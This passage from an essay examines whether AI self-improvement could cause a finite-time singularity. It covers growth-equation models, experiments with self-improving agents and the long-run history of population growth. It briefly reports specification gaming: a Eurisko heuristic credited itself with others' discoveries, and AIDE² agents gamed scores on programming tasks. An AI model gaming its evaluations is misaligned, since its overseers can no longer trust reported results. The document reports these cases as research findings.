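In the top equation, the community grows by as much computing power as its budget buys. In the bottom one, computing power per dollar doubles every four years if c stays at 1, and every two years if c is 2. Together they give dc/dt ≈ 0.087 × (c² − 1) + R. When c is large, the c² term dominates, so this reduces to the growth equation with m = 2.

If R is 1, each year's spending is enough to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff found that c would then go to infinity in four to five years. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback soon matters more than the initial investment.

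Solomonoff thought R = 0.1 was realistic. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand machines would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices they would cost $100 million, and a budget of $10 million a year would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He didn't take the infinity literally. He expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time, and noted that this depended on technologies no one had yet discovered, for which "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

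### How little feedback is enough?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers speed up exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

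Moravec considered his starting assumption "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He weakened the assumption step by step, but his model still produced a singularity unless computing power rose only in proportion to knowledge, which gives m = 1. The singularity returned when he let computing power rise as the square of knowledge, which gives m = 2.

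Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the range between those two cases also leads to a singularity, which he had not expected. Moving the exponent closer to 1 only delays it. If k = 1, the starting level is 1 and the exponent is (n + 1)/n, the singularity comes at time n, so an exponent of 2 gives time 1, 1.1 gives time 10, and 1.01 gives time 100.

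He then made the growth rate rise slightly faster than in proportion to capability, by multiplying capability by 1 plus its logarithm instead of raising it to a power. Growth was faster than any exponential but had no singularity.

Ord shows why this happens by letting the speed of growth be any positive function f(A), not necessarily a power of A. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). There is a finite-time singularity if and only if this integral is finite.

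When f(A) = A log A, the tenth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth about a hundredth as long, and so on. The total time is therefore roughly proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows very slowly but without limit. When m = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is proportional to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds 2. The doubling times shrink towards zero in both cases, but they shrink fast enough to keep the total time finite only in the second case.

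From inside such a process, it would be hard to tell growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that is only very fast. If dA/dt = A log A, then A is finite at every date, but starting from 2 it reaches about 7 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 million billion at time 4.

Such a relationship could arise if each researcher became slightly more productive as the community grew. Ord suggests that a researcher's contribution might rise with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, because ideas spill over between people. Kurzweil made a similar suggestion in 2003, partly because he doubted that a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. Ord admits that growth would easily leave this narrow range if there were a little crowding or if ideas became a little harder to find.

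Other kinds of growth besides hyperbolic can also reach a singularity in finite time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, states that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. That is true of the equation with A^m, but Ord lists other forms of f(A) for which A also becomes infinite at a definite date. For example, growth is faster than any hyperbola if f(A) is A × (log A)², and it lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment if f(A) is e^A.

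### Generation time

All the equations so far assume that each gain immediately helps produce the next, but real feedback loops take time. A better chip can't help design its successor until someone has manufactured it, and a new AI model can't do research until its training has finished. Ord calls the time one loop takes the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

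Suppose each generation takes one year and adds A² to the system's capability, A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in five years. If the same improvement were continuous, so that dA/dt = A², capability would go to infinity after one year, when the step-by-step system has only reached 2. The step-by-step system still grows faster than any exponential, but its capability is finite at any given date because it has taken a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount.

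The same is true however large the steps are, as long as the generation time stays above some minimum. A blow-up requires infinitely many trips around the loop in a finite time. Ord proves that a process of this kind has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.
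- The gains add up to infinity, so that capability has no upper limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to 2, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't meet it, because their sum grows without limit even though each generation is shorter than the last. Similarly, a quantity A that grows at a rate of A log A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the time it takes to reach higher and higher values also grows without limit.

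A system can't make up for failing one condition by doing very well on the other. In Ord's most extreme example, a system's nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2^A. It grows extremely fast but never reaches a singularity. Another system's nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. Because its generation times shrink slightly faster, it reaches a singularity after about a hundred years.

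Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% gains meets at most half of the requirement. Even if every generation took half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many passed within a few years, capability would end up 21% above where it started.

A falling doubling time can be misleading. In the example with one-year steps, capability doubles once in the first year and almost eleven times in the fifth, so the doubling time is heading towards zero. But each generation still takes a year, and there is no blow-up. Ord therefore recommends tracking doubling time and generation time separately.

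How far the generation time could fall depends on the loop. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. The very short loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

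Training time is important because self-improvement might shorten it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) respond to the objection that each new generation of AI could take months to train by noting that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past and might continue to shorten it. Ord agrees that this could continue for some time, but he expects the time between generations to reach a minimum eventually.

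It is hard to imagine a loop of designing, building and testing that takes no time, so Ord's theorem is a strong argument against a finite-time singularity. It is a much weaker argument against a technological singularity, which doesn't require infinite growth.

### What happens when the loop stops getting shorter?

Ord sketches a path on which each trip around the loop multiplies capability by a constant factor, while the generation time falls to a floor. He divides it into four phases:

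1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work, and the generation time falls. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Capability grows exponentially again, but at the pace of machines.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

A made-up example shows how much difference a minimum time per round of self-improvement makes. Suppose each round raises capability by 10%, the first takes a year, and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years, and capability goes to infinity at the end of the tenth. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. Rounds reach that minimum after a little over nine years and 24 rounds, when capability has risen almost tenfold. From then on, capability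 doubles about every seven months.

The floor on generation time removes the mathematical singularity, but it only slightly delays when capability reaches a hundred times its starting level, from 9.9 years to 11.3. With a constant generation time of one year, this would take 49 years. Whether minds far beyond the human level could arrive within a few decades therefore depends more on how far the generation time falls than on whether it ever reaches zero.

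If each trip added a fixed amount to capability instead of a fixed percentage, growth after the floor would be linear. The outcome still depends on whether the percentage gains hold steady, as in Chalmers's argument.

Growth may also level off early. Sandberg describes the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling, and suggests that knowledge might follow it if the number of useful facts is finite. The singularity would then be the steep middle of the curve, a brief period in which we go from having little technology to having nearly all that is possible. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before any singularity, but say that no one knows at what point growth in AI research would start to slow.

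Even a process that never accelerates on its own could cause trouble. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and it then sped up no further, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. People would have a tenth of the time to adapt to each advance.

### What measurements can show

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating m by plotting the speed of improvement against capability, both on logarithmic scales, and measuring the slope. A slope above 1 would be a warning sign of a singularity.

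Ord's results show why such a test can't be conclusive. Whether a process blows up depends on what happens at every higher level of capability, without limit, and any data covers only a small part of that range. For example, suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, and would never blow up, though many people would conclude from the first three months that growth was hyperbolic. The reverse mistake is also possible, since a process with m below 1 today could have m above 1 later.

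Assuming that m stays constant avoids this difficulty, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Ord still counts a measured value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also want to know whether m is changing and how much further the generation time could fall, and he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times.

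Near the borderline, even assuming a constant m doesn't help much. Take two systems that both start by growing at 10% a year, one with m = 0.99 and the other with m = 1.01. They reach a hundredfold gain after 47 and 45 years, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Only the system with m = 1.01 ever blows up, and it does so in year 1000. For most purposes this distinction doesn't matter, because the two systems don't differ in any important way for centuries. The harder practical problem is that a system with m well above 1 today may not stay there long enough to get far beyond the human level.

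### Singularities that come from the measure

The value of m also depends on the measure one chooses. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess and Go. Ratings in these games usually follow the Elo system, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. As Ord points out, steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same record suggests steeply diminishing returns (m = 0) when progress is measured in Elo points, but gives m = 1 when it is measured in odds.

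Jafari and colleagues state that rescaling the scores on individual benchmarks doesn't change their estimated slope, but the chess example shows that this can't be true in general. A measured m means little unless the scale measures something meaningful, such as the number of researchers a given computer can run.

Whether a quantity reaches a finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of scale than m does. Taking logarithms can turn faster-than-exponential growth into ordinary growth, but if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

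Some changes of scale, however, can make an infinity appear or disappear. Suppose an AI system fails at one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and becomes infinite if the system ever becomes perfectly reliable. Measured as a success rate, the same progress runs from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and finally to 100%, which is an improvement but hardly a historic break. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where early equations gave infinite values. Physicists took decades to establish that those infinities came from the choice of coordinates.

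He thinks a widely used measure of AI progress could mislead people in this way. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a "time horizon" for AI models, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A model with an infinite time horizon could reliably complete tasks of that kind at any length, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might be able to do much harder work with far less computing power.

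## What have existing self-improving systems done?

Several systems already improve themselves, and some have done so for a very long time. The record of the simplest one is enough to refute the claim that every self-improving system leads to a singularity.

### A compiler that compiles itself

As Yudkowsky pointed out, an optimizing compiler gains little from running on its own code more than once. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. Suppose they add an optimization that makes every translated program 20% faster. The old compiler translates the new source code, producing a compiler that contains the optimization but doesn't yet run faster itself. That compiler translates the same source code again, and the result runs 20% faster. Another round changes nothing, because the faster compiler applies the same rules as the slower one and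 so produces the same output. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, routinely compare successive copies, since any difference would point to a bug.

Compilers that restructure programs more deeply might gain a little more. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests with illustrative figures that such a program might gain 20% from its first pass over its own code, 3% from the next, and nothing after a few more. Each pass only makes the compiler faster, and people still have to devise new optimizations.

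Yampolskiy contrasts this with recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. He adds that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns. That doesn't follow, because the remaining improvements could get harder faster than the system gets better at making them.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build programs that could improve much more than their own speed. His program AM, from the 1970s, started with simple ideas about sets and with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. It made new concepts by altering short definitions in the programming language Lisp, and it rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. But its heuristics never changed, and they became less useful as it moved away from sets.

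Eurisko followed in the early 1980s. It stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could alter them too, including the heuristics for altering heuristics. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won a national tournament of the war game *Traveller* in 1981 and 1982. In one failure, a heuristic rose to the top of the rankings by adding its own name to the list of contributors to other heuristics' discoveries.

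Eurisko eventually stalled as well. In 1983 Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. Changing a short definition slightly often produced another meaningful concept, but longer definitions usually turned into nonsense. Longer definitions also have far more possible versions. If each part can take 20 forms, a three-part definition has 8,000 versions and a ten-part definition has about ten trillion.

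### The bootstrap fallacy and the case of evolution

By the 2000s, many AI researchers had concluded from such failures that a machine could not improve itself without limit, and they called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examined their conclusion by asking whether there is a level of capability, which he called universality, at which a learning system can go on improving itself indefinitely.

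There were reasonable arguments against universality. Every animal seems to have a limit on what it can learn, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they try. For fifty years, programs had either learned within a predefined area or been general but acquired their knowledge from programmers. There is also a theoretical reason to expect such limits, since a system learns quickly by making strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions narrow what it can learn.

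Evolution is Hall's main counterexample outside human thought. Like AM, natural selection searches and builds structure, and more structure means more possibilities to search. Evolution should therefore have stopped at single-celled life, if the reasoning that explains AM's failure applied to it. Hall infers from its continued progress that some technique keeps reducing the search as complexity grows, but he doesn't identify the technique.

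Biology offers several possible examples, because natural selection has improved the supply of variations that it later chooses from. Sexual reproduction can combine useful mutations from two lineages in one descendant, whereas in asexual reproduction both must arise in the same lineage. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it during development, so they don't each need a matching mutation. Learning lets an animal survive with instincts that are only half right, which gives selection time to refine them. In all these cases, small genetic changes can produce workable animals, much as small changes to AM's short definitions produced workable concepts.

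Evolution got better at evolving and has continued for about four billion years, but it has not become a runaway process. Selection still works blindly, through births and deaths. Generations also became longer in some of the most complex lineages. A bacterium can divide in less than an hour, while an elephant generation takes about 25 years.

Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions and eventually die, but others with different assumptions carry on, and there is no obvious limit to what they can learn together. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement probably requires a whole community of minds at the level of research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than many people imagined.

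His guess that the threshold is an IQ of about 140 is based on little more than the share of people who become scientists and engineers. The larger problem is that a system can learn without limit and still not learn faster and faster, as happens when its growth exponent is below 1.

### The Gödel machine

Unlike the compiler, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its code, its goal, and the available information about its environment. It makes a change only if it finds a proof that the change has higher expected utility than leaving the old code running and continuing to search. The proof must therefore account for better rewrites that the old code might find later.

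This requirement protects the machine from harmful changes, but it also rules out almost every useful one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding program that might benefit from a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying language model uses it and which tasks the program is given. A proof that it helps would need an exact mathematical description of both, which better theorem-proving software wouldn't supply.

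Even in theory, no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, as *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) shows. A Gödel machine could therefore be completely free to rewrite itself and never do so.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its code instead of proving that they are improvements. It begins with one coding agent, a language model inside a scaffold, the code that gives the model tools and organises its work. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

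After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The archive mattered because two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

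The language model stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. When Zhang and colleagues also froze the agent that made the changes, the early gains quickly tapered off. This is good evidence that using improved agents to make later changes helped.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made more of the improver editable. The earlier Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should work on next, and hyperagents could rewrite that procedure too. Their scores on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 rounds, but the editable procedure brought no clear advantage there. Its main benefit came outside coding, where skill at the task and skill at rewriting one's own code are less alike. On a test of predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71, but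 it did not improve when the improver stayed fixed. Part of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required format.

AIDE² is a more recent test, and a more demanding one because it tries to improve an agent that does AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it for eight days. An outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of an inner agent, which then worked on tasks such as training models and designing algorithms within a fixed budget. The system accepted a rewrite only if it improved results on data that the inner agent couldn't see.

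It accepted seven changes, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the original tasks. Two of the seven improvements came in the first six steps, and the other five took another 79. The language models, the outer agent and the rule for accepting changes stayed fixed.

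Unlike Eurisko's self-promoting heuristic, the AIDE² agents became less likely to game their scores. On a separate set of programming tasks, their rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. One rewrite also fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever any test case failed.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, works on the infrastructure that AI models run on. According to Google Cloud, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the scores guide the next proposals. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and sped up another common AI routine by as much as 32.5%. Its improvements to scheduling recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google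 AI that writes its own code* describes a circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified and that engineers planned to include in a future AI chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent's algorithms were in use across critical parts of the company's infrastructure by 2026.

These savings are valuable at Google's scale, and they feed back into AlphaEvolve, since faster training helps produce the models it uses. But the feedback is weak. Making a routine 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%. If that saves 1% of training time, the routine accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%.

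### Does a better agent make a better improver?

Each new agent may be stronger than the last even if the process that produces them isn't improving. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need to compare the old and new versions of that process, starting both from the same system and giving them the same resources.

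Srikanth and colleagues call their version of this comparison an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and used it in place of the human-built outer agent for further rounds of improvement. After 50 more steps, three runs with the new outer agent averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the human-built one. The runs with the new agent reached their final range in about 20 steps instead of 40, but results varied too much between runs to show that it was faster.

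*Hyperagents* provides clearer evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested improvers developed on paper review and robotics on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, these improvers produced agents with a median score of 0.63, while the original improver's median stayed at zero. The improvers had learned general habits, such as keeping a record of what had worked.

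The advantage shrank when all parts of the hyperagent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, systems with an experienced improver reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this task, experience seems to have sped up early progress more than it raised the score the systems could eventually reach. The study doesn't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

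*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in the scope of the changes and the length of the comparison. Its system, MetaRSI-v1, can change a model's training data, scaffold and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the instructions for choosing among these changes. A small open model played every role in improving itself, and its average score on four benchmarks rose from 40% to 51% after one full cycle.

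The researchers then split the experiment in two. The original improver added 4.9 points in the next cycle, while a revised improver added 7.2. This is the best direct evidence here that a system improved its ability to improve, though revising the improver used a separate budget.

Even so, the gains shrank until, by the fifth cycle, the revised improver was adding only 1.4 points and the original 0.7. Their total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points, respectively. The system had become better at improving itself, but the difficulty of making further progress had grown faster.

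| System and test | What could change | Rounds | Start | End | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | The coding agent's scaffold | 80 | 20% | 50% | Language model, parent selection, tests |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | The scaffold and the procedure for improving it | 80 | 8.4% | 26.7% | Language model, parent selection, tests |
| AIDE², research tasks | The inner agent's scaffold | 99 | 0.703 | 0.778 | Language models, outer agent, acceptance rule |
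| MetaRSI-v1, four benchmarks | Data, scaffold, weights and scheduling instructions | 5 cycles | 40% | 66% | Top-level reviser, tests, release rule |

### Which loops keep going?

Many of these results depend on how much of the improving system is itself improved. When a compiler compiles itself, only its speed carries over to the next round, so the gains stop almost at once. The faster routine that AlphaEvolve found affects only a small part of model training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress slowed sooner when researchers kept the agent that makes the changes fixed.

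But full control over its own improvement process isn't enough for a system to make great progress, as the Gödel machine shows, and it isn't always necessary. Programs became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves, using learning algorithms that people had designed and that never changed. Each improvement gave the program a stronger opponent to learn from, and the rules reliably determined the result of every game.

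The fixed parts of these systems matter if they become the bottleneck, and in the scaffold-rewriting programs the obvious candidate is the language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 50% with the model used during its development and 59.5% when the researchers substituted a newer one. That gain came from the people and computers that produced the newer model, all of them outside the self-improvement loop.

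Tan and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They call a closed loop an amplifier, which can make better use of abilities the model already has but can't create knowledge it lacks. On their account, any genuine gain needs outside information, which fits the fading gains in their experiment. But they count test results as outside information, so a system that could run its own experiments and get reliable results would have a steady supply.

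### Do weak systems tell us much about stronger ones?

Hall answered the bootstrap fallacy by arguing that nearly all the evidence for it came from brains and programs below the level needed for self-improvement. In his work on self-reproducing machines, John von Neumann had argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. If self-improvement has a similar threshold, failures below it, however many, would be weak evidence about what happens above it.

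The history of AI gives this reply some support, since Eurisko's failure was a poor guide to what later programs could do. In 2007, automatic programming was so undeveloped that Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Within two decades, programs were rewriting their own code and sometimes outperforming versions that engineers had built by hand.

The reply is much weaker if it doesn't specify the threshold, because any failure can then be blamed on falling short of it. One can at least check whether stronger models' gains shrink more slowly in the same kind of loop. Tan and colleagues let six leading models improve their own scaffolds over three cycles. The models' average score on a test of computer tasks rose by 7.3 points, then 2.8, then 1.2, reaching 91.3%.

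Scores can't exceed 100%, so some slowing was inevitable. But gains also shrank when measured by the odds of success, which, calculated from the average scores, rose by 72%, then 32%, then 15%. How much of its original gain a model kept in the next cycle depended mainly on how much room for improvement it had left, not on how strong it was.

This is evidence that putting a stronger model into the same small loop isn't enough to keep it going. It is much weaker evidence about a loop in which each model designs and trains its successor, because the models in this experiment couldn't change their own weights.

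## Has civilisation as a whole been accelerating itself?

Hall thought the scientific community was the best example of a system that can keep improving without limit. But scientists depend on farmers to feed them, schools to train their successors and an economy to pay for their equipment. Together they form a larger self-improving system. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people and more research.

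The loop depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. If a village grows from 100 people to 200, each person has half as much land, but if a newcomer works out a better way to rotate crops, it works as well for 200 people as for 100. Kremer (1993) points out in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that the cost of an invention doesn't depend on how many people use it. A larger population should therefore produce more inventions, all of which everyone can use.

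### A date for infinity

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". As fruit flies multiply in a bottle, they compete for food and their growth rate falls. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might be better at protecting itself against nature, and its growth rate might rise.

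The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and found that this formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent, m, of about 2. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and N goes to infinity in November 2026. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own day, and Napoleon to within 30.

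The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show that a fixed formula was hopeless for a system that adapts. Von Foerster's paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the average family to just above two children.

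The formula was fairly accurate for three decades. It gives 4.0 billion people for 1980 and 5.0 billion for 1990, and the actual figures were about 4.5 and 5.3 billion. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's prediction at the halfway point in 1994. After that, the formula quickly diverged from the actual population. It gives 10.9 billion for 2010, when there were about 7 billion people, and 179 billion for November 2025.

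The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, according to a figure published a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error, because if the population were going to become infinite five and a half years from now, the formula would put it above 30 billion today.

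The formula had to fail before it reached infinity, and it did so about thirty years early.

### A million years of population

Kremer, an economist, offered an explanation of why population might have grown hyperbolically for so long. In his simplest model, output depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1 − α)

Y is output, A is technology, p is population and T is a fixed amount of land. Because α is below 1, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises when income is above a subsistence level and falls when it is below. Better technology therefore increases the population rather than income per person. If 1 − α is one third, population rises as the cube of technology, so a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people at the same standard of living.

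He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Since population follows technology, its growth rate must also be proportional to its size. That gives m = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had found.

The result also holds under a weaker assumption about research. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and α is two thirds, m falls to about 1.7, still well above 1.

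Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years. The table shows a selection, and its last column is the growth rate divided by the population in billions. This ratio would be constant if the growth rate were exactly proportional to population.

| Year | Population | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
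| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1650 | 545 million | 0.23% | 0.41% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The last column varies by a factor of twenty, so the fit is loose. But the growth rate rose almost 7,000-fold between the first row and 1960, which no model with a constant growth rate can explain.

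The correlation alone doesn't show that more people cause more invention. Comparing modern countries wouldn't show it either, because ideas cross borders. Kremer noted that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people as Zaire could. So he looked for societies that had no contact with one another.

At the end of the last ice age, rising seas isolated several populations for roughly ten thousand years. If larger populations invent more, the people on the largest landmass should have had the most advanced technology when European ships reconnected them.

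The results follow that order. In 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had stayed in contact, had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had farming and cities but only about 0.4 people per square kilometre, and Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, had about 0.03. Tasmania, which was much smaller, lost some of its original technology. On Flinders Island, which was smaller still, the population died out after several thousand years. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, notes that Kremer saw these last two cases as a possible sign that knowledge can decay, though he thought this mattered little for the world as a whole.

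This is good evidence that people drove invention, but it rests on five cases. Larger landmasses also tend to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, an explanation Jared Diamond later made famous. Eurasia might have been ahead for that reason even if its number of potential inventors made no difference.

### One curve or several jumps?

In Kremer's account, the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause. Output per person barely changed for thousands of years, but knowledge kept accumulating. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* describes this as slow, haphazard progress that was about to take off.

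Hanson read the same history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In his 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he modelled two million years of world output as three periods of ordinary exponential growth. In the round numbers he later used, the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. He thought the pattern weakly suggested that a fourth period might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

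If history follows a single hyperbola, acceleration is built into the loop, and only an outside change can stop it. In Hanson's version, m is 1 for nearly all of history, and growth speeds up again only when something new happens. This has happened twice, which is little evidence for predicting a third jump.

David Roodman again used a single curve to model long-run growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures instead of just one. When he fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, nearly all the futures ended in a finite-time singularity, and the median date was 2047.

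Roodman took the model's infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady modern growth makes it look, not as a forecast. He found that a version of the model with exhaustible natural resources could produce a collapse instead. He also reported that growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution, and slower in recent decades, than the model would have predicted from earlier data.

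In a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel argued that population and output figures for most of history are little better than guesses, so a curve that fits them may reflect the assumptions of the historians who made them. He also argued that the hyperbola fits largely because growth in the industrial era was so much faster than in everything before it. Within the farming era, the evidence for steadily rising growth is weak, and a few separate transitions would explain the record about as well.

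Kremer's own population series supports him on the farming era. Population grew by an average of 0.12% a year in the millennium before AD 1 and by only 0.04% in the millennium after it, even though it was more than three times as large at the start of the later period. Plagues and collapsing empires may explain the slowdown, but then the hyperbola holds only as an average over very long periods. Civilisation clearly grew much faster in 1960 than in 1000 BC, but it is much less certain that its growth followed a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date.

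### Why the acceleration stopped

In Kremer's simple model, any extra income turns into extra people. This was roughly true for most of history, because better-fed families had more surviving children. But in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, technology improved too fast for population growth to keep up, so incomes rose and stayed high. Families then began to have fewer children. More children survived, so parents needed fewer births to reach the family size they wanted. Schooling also made each child more expensive, and women gained access to paid work and contraception.

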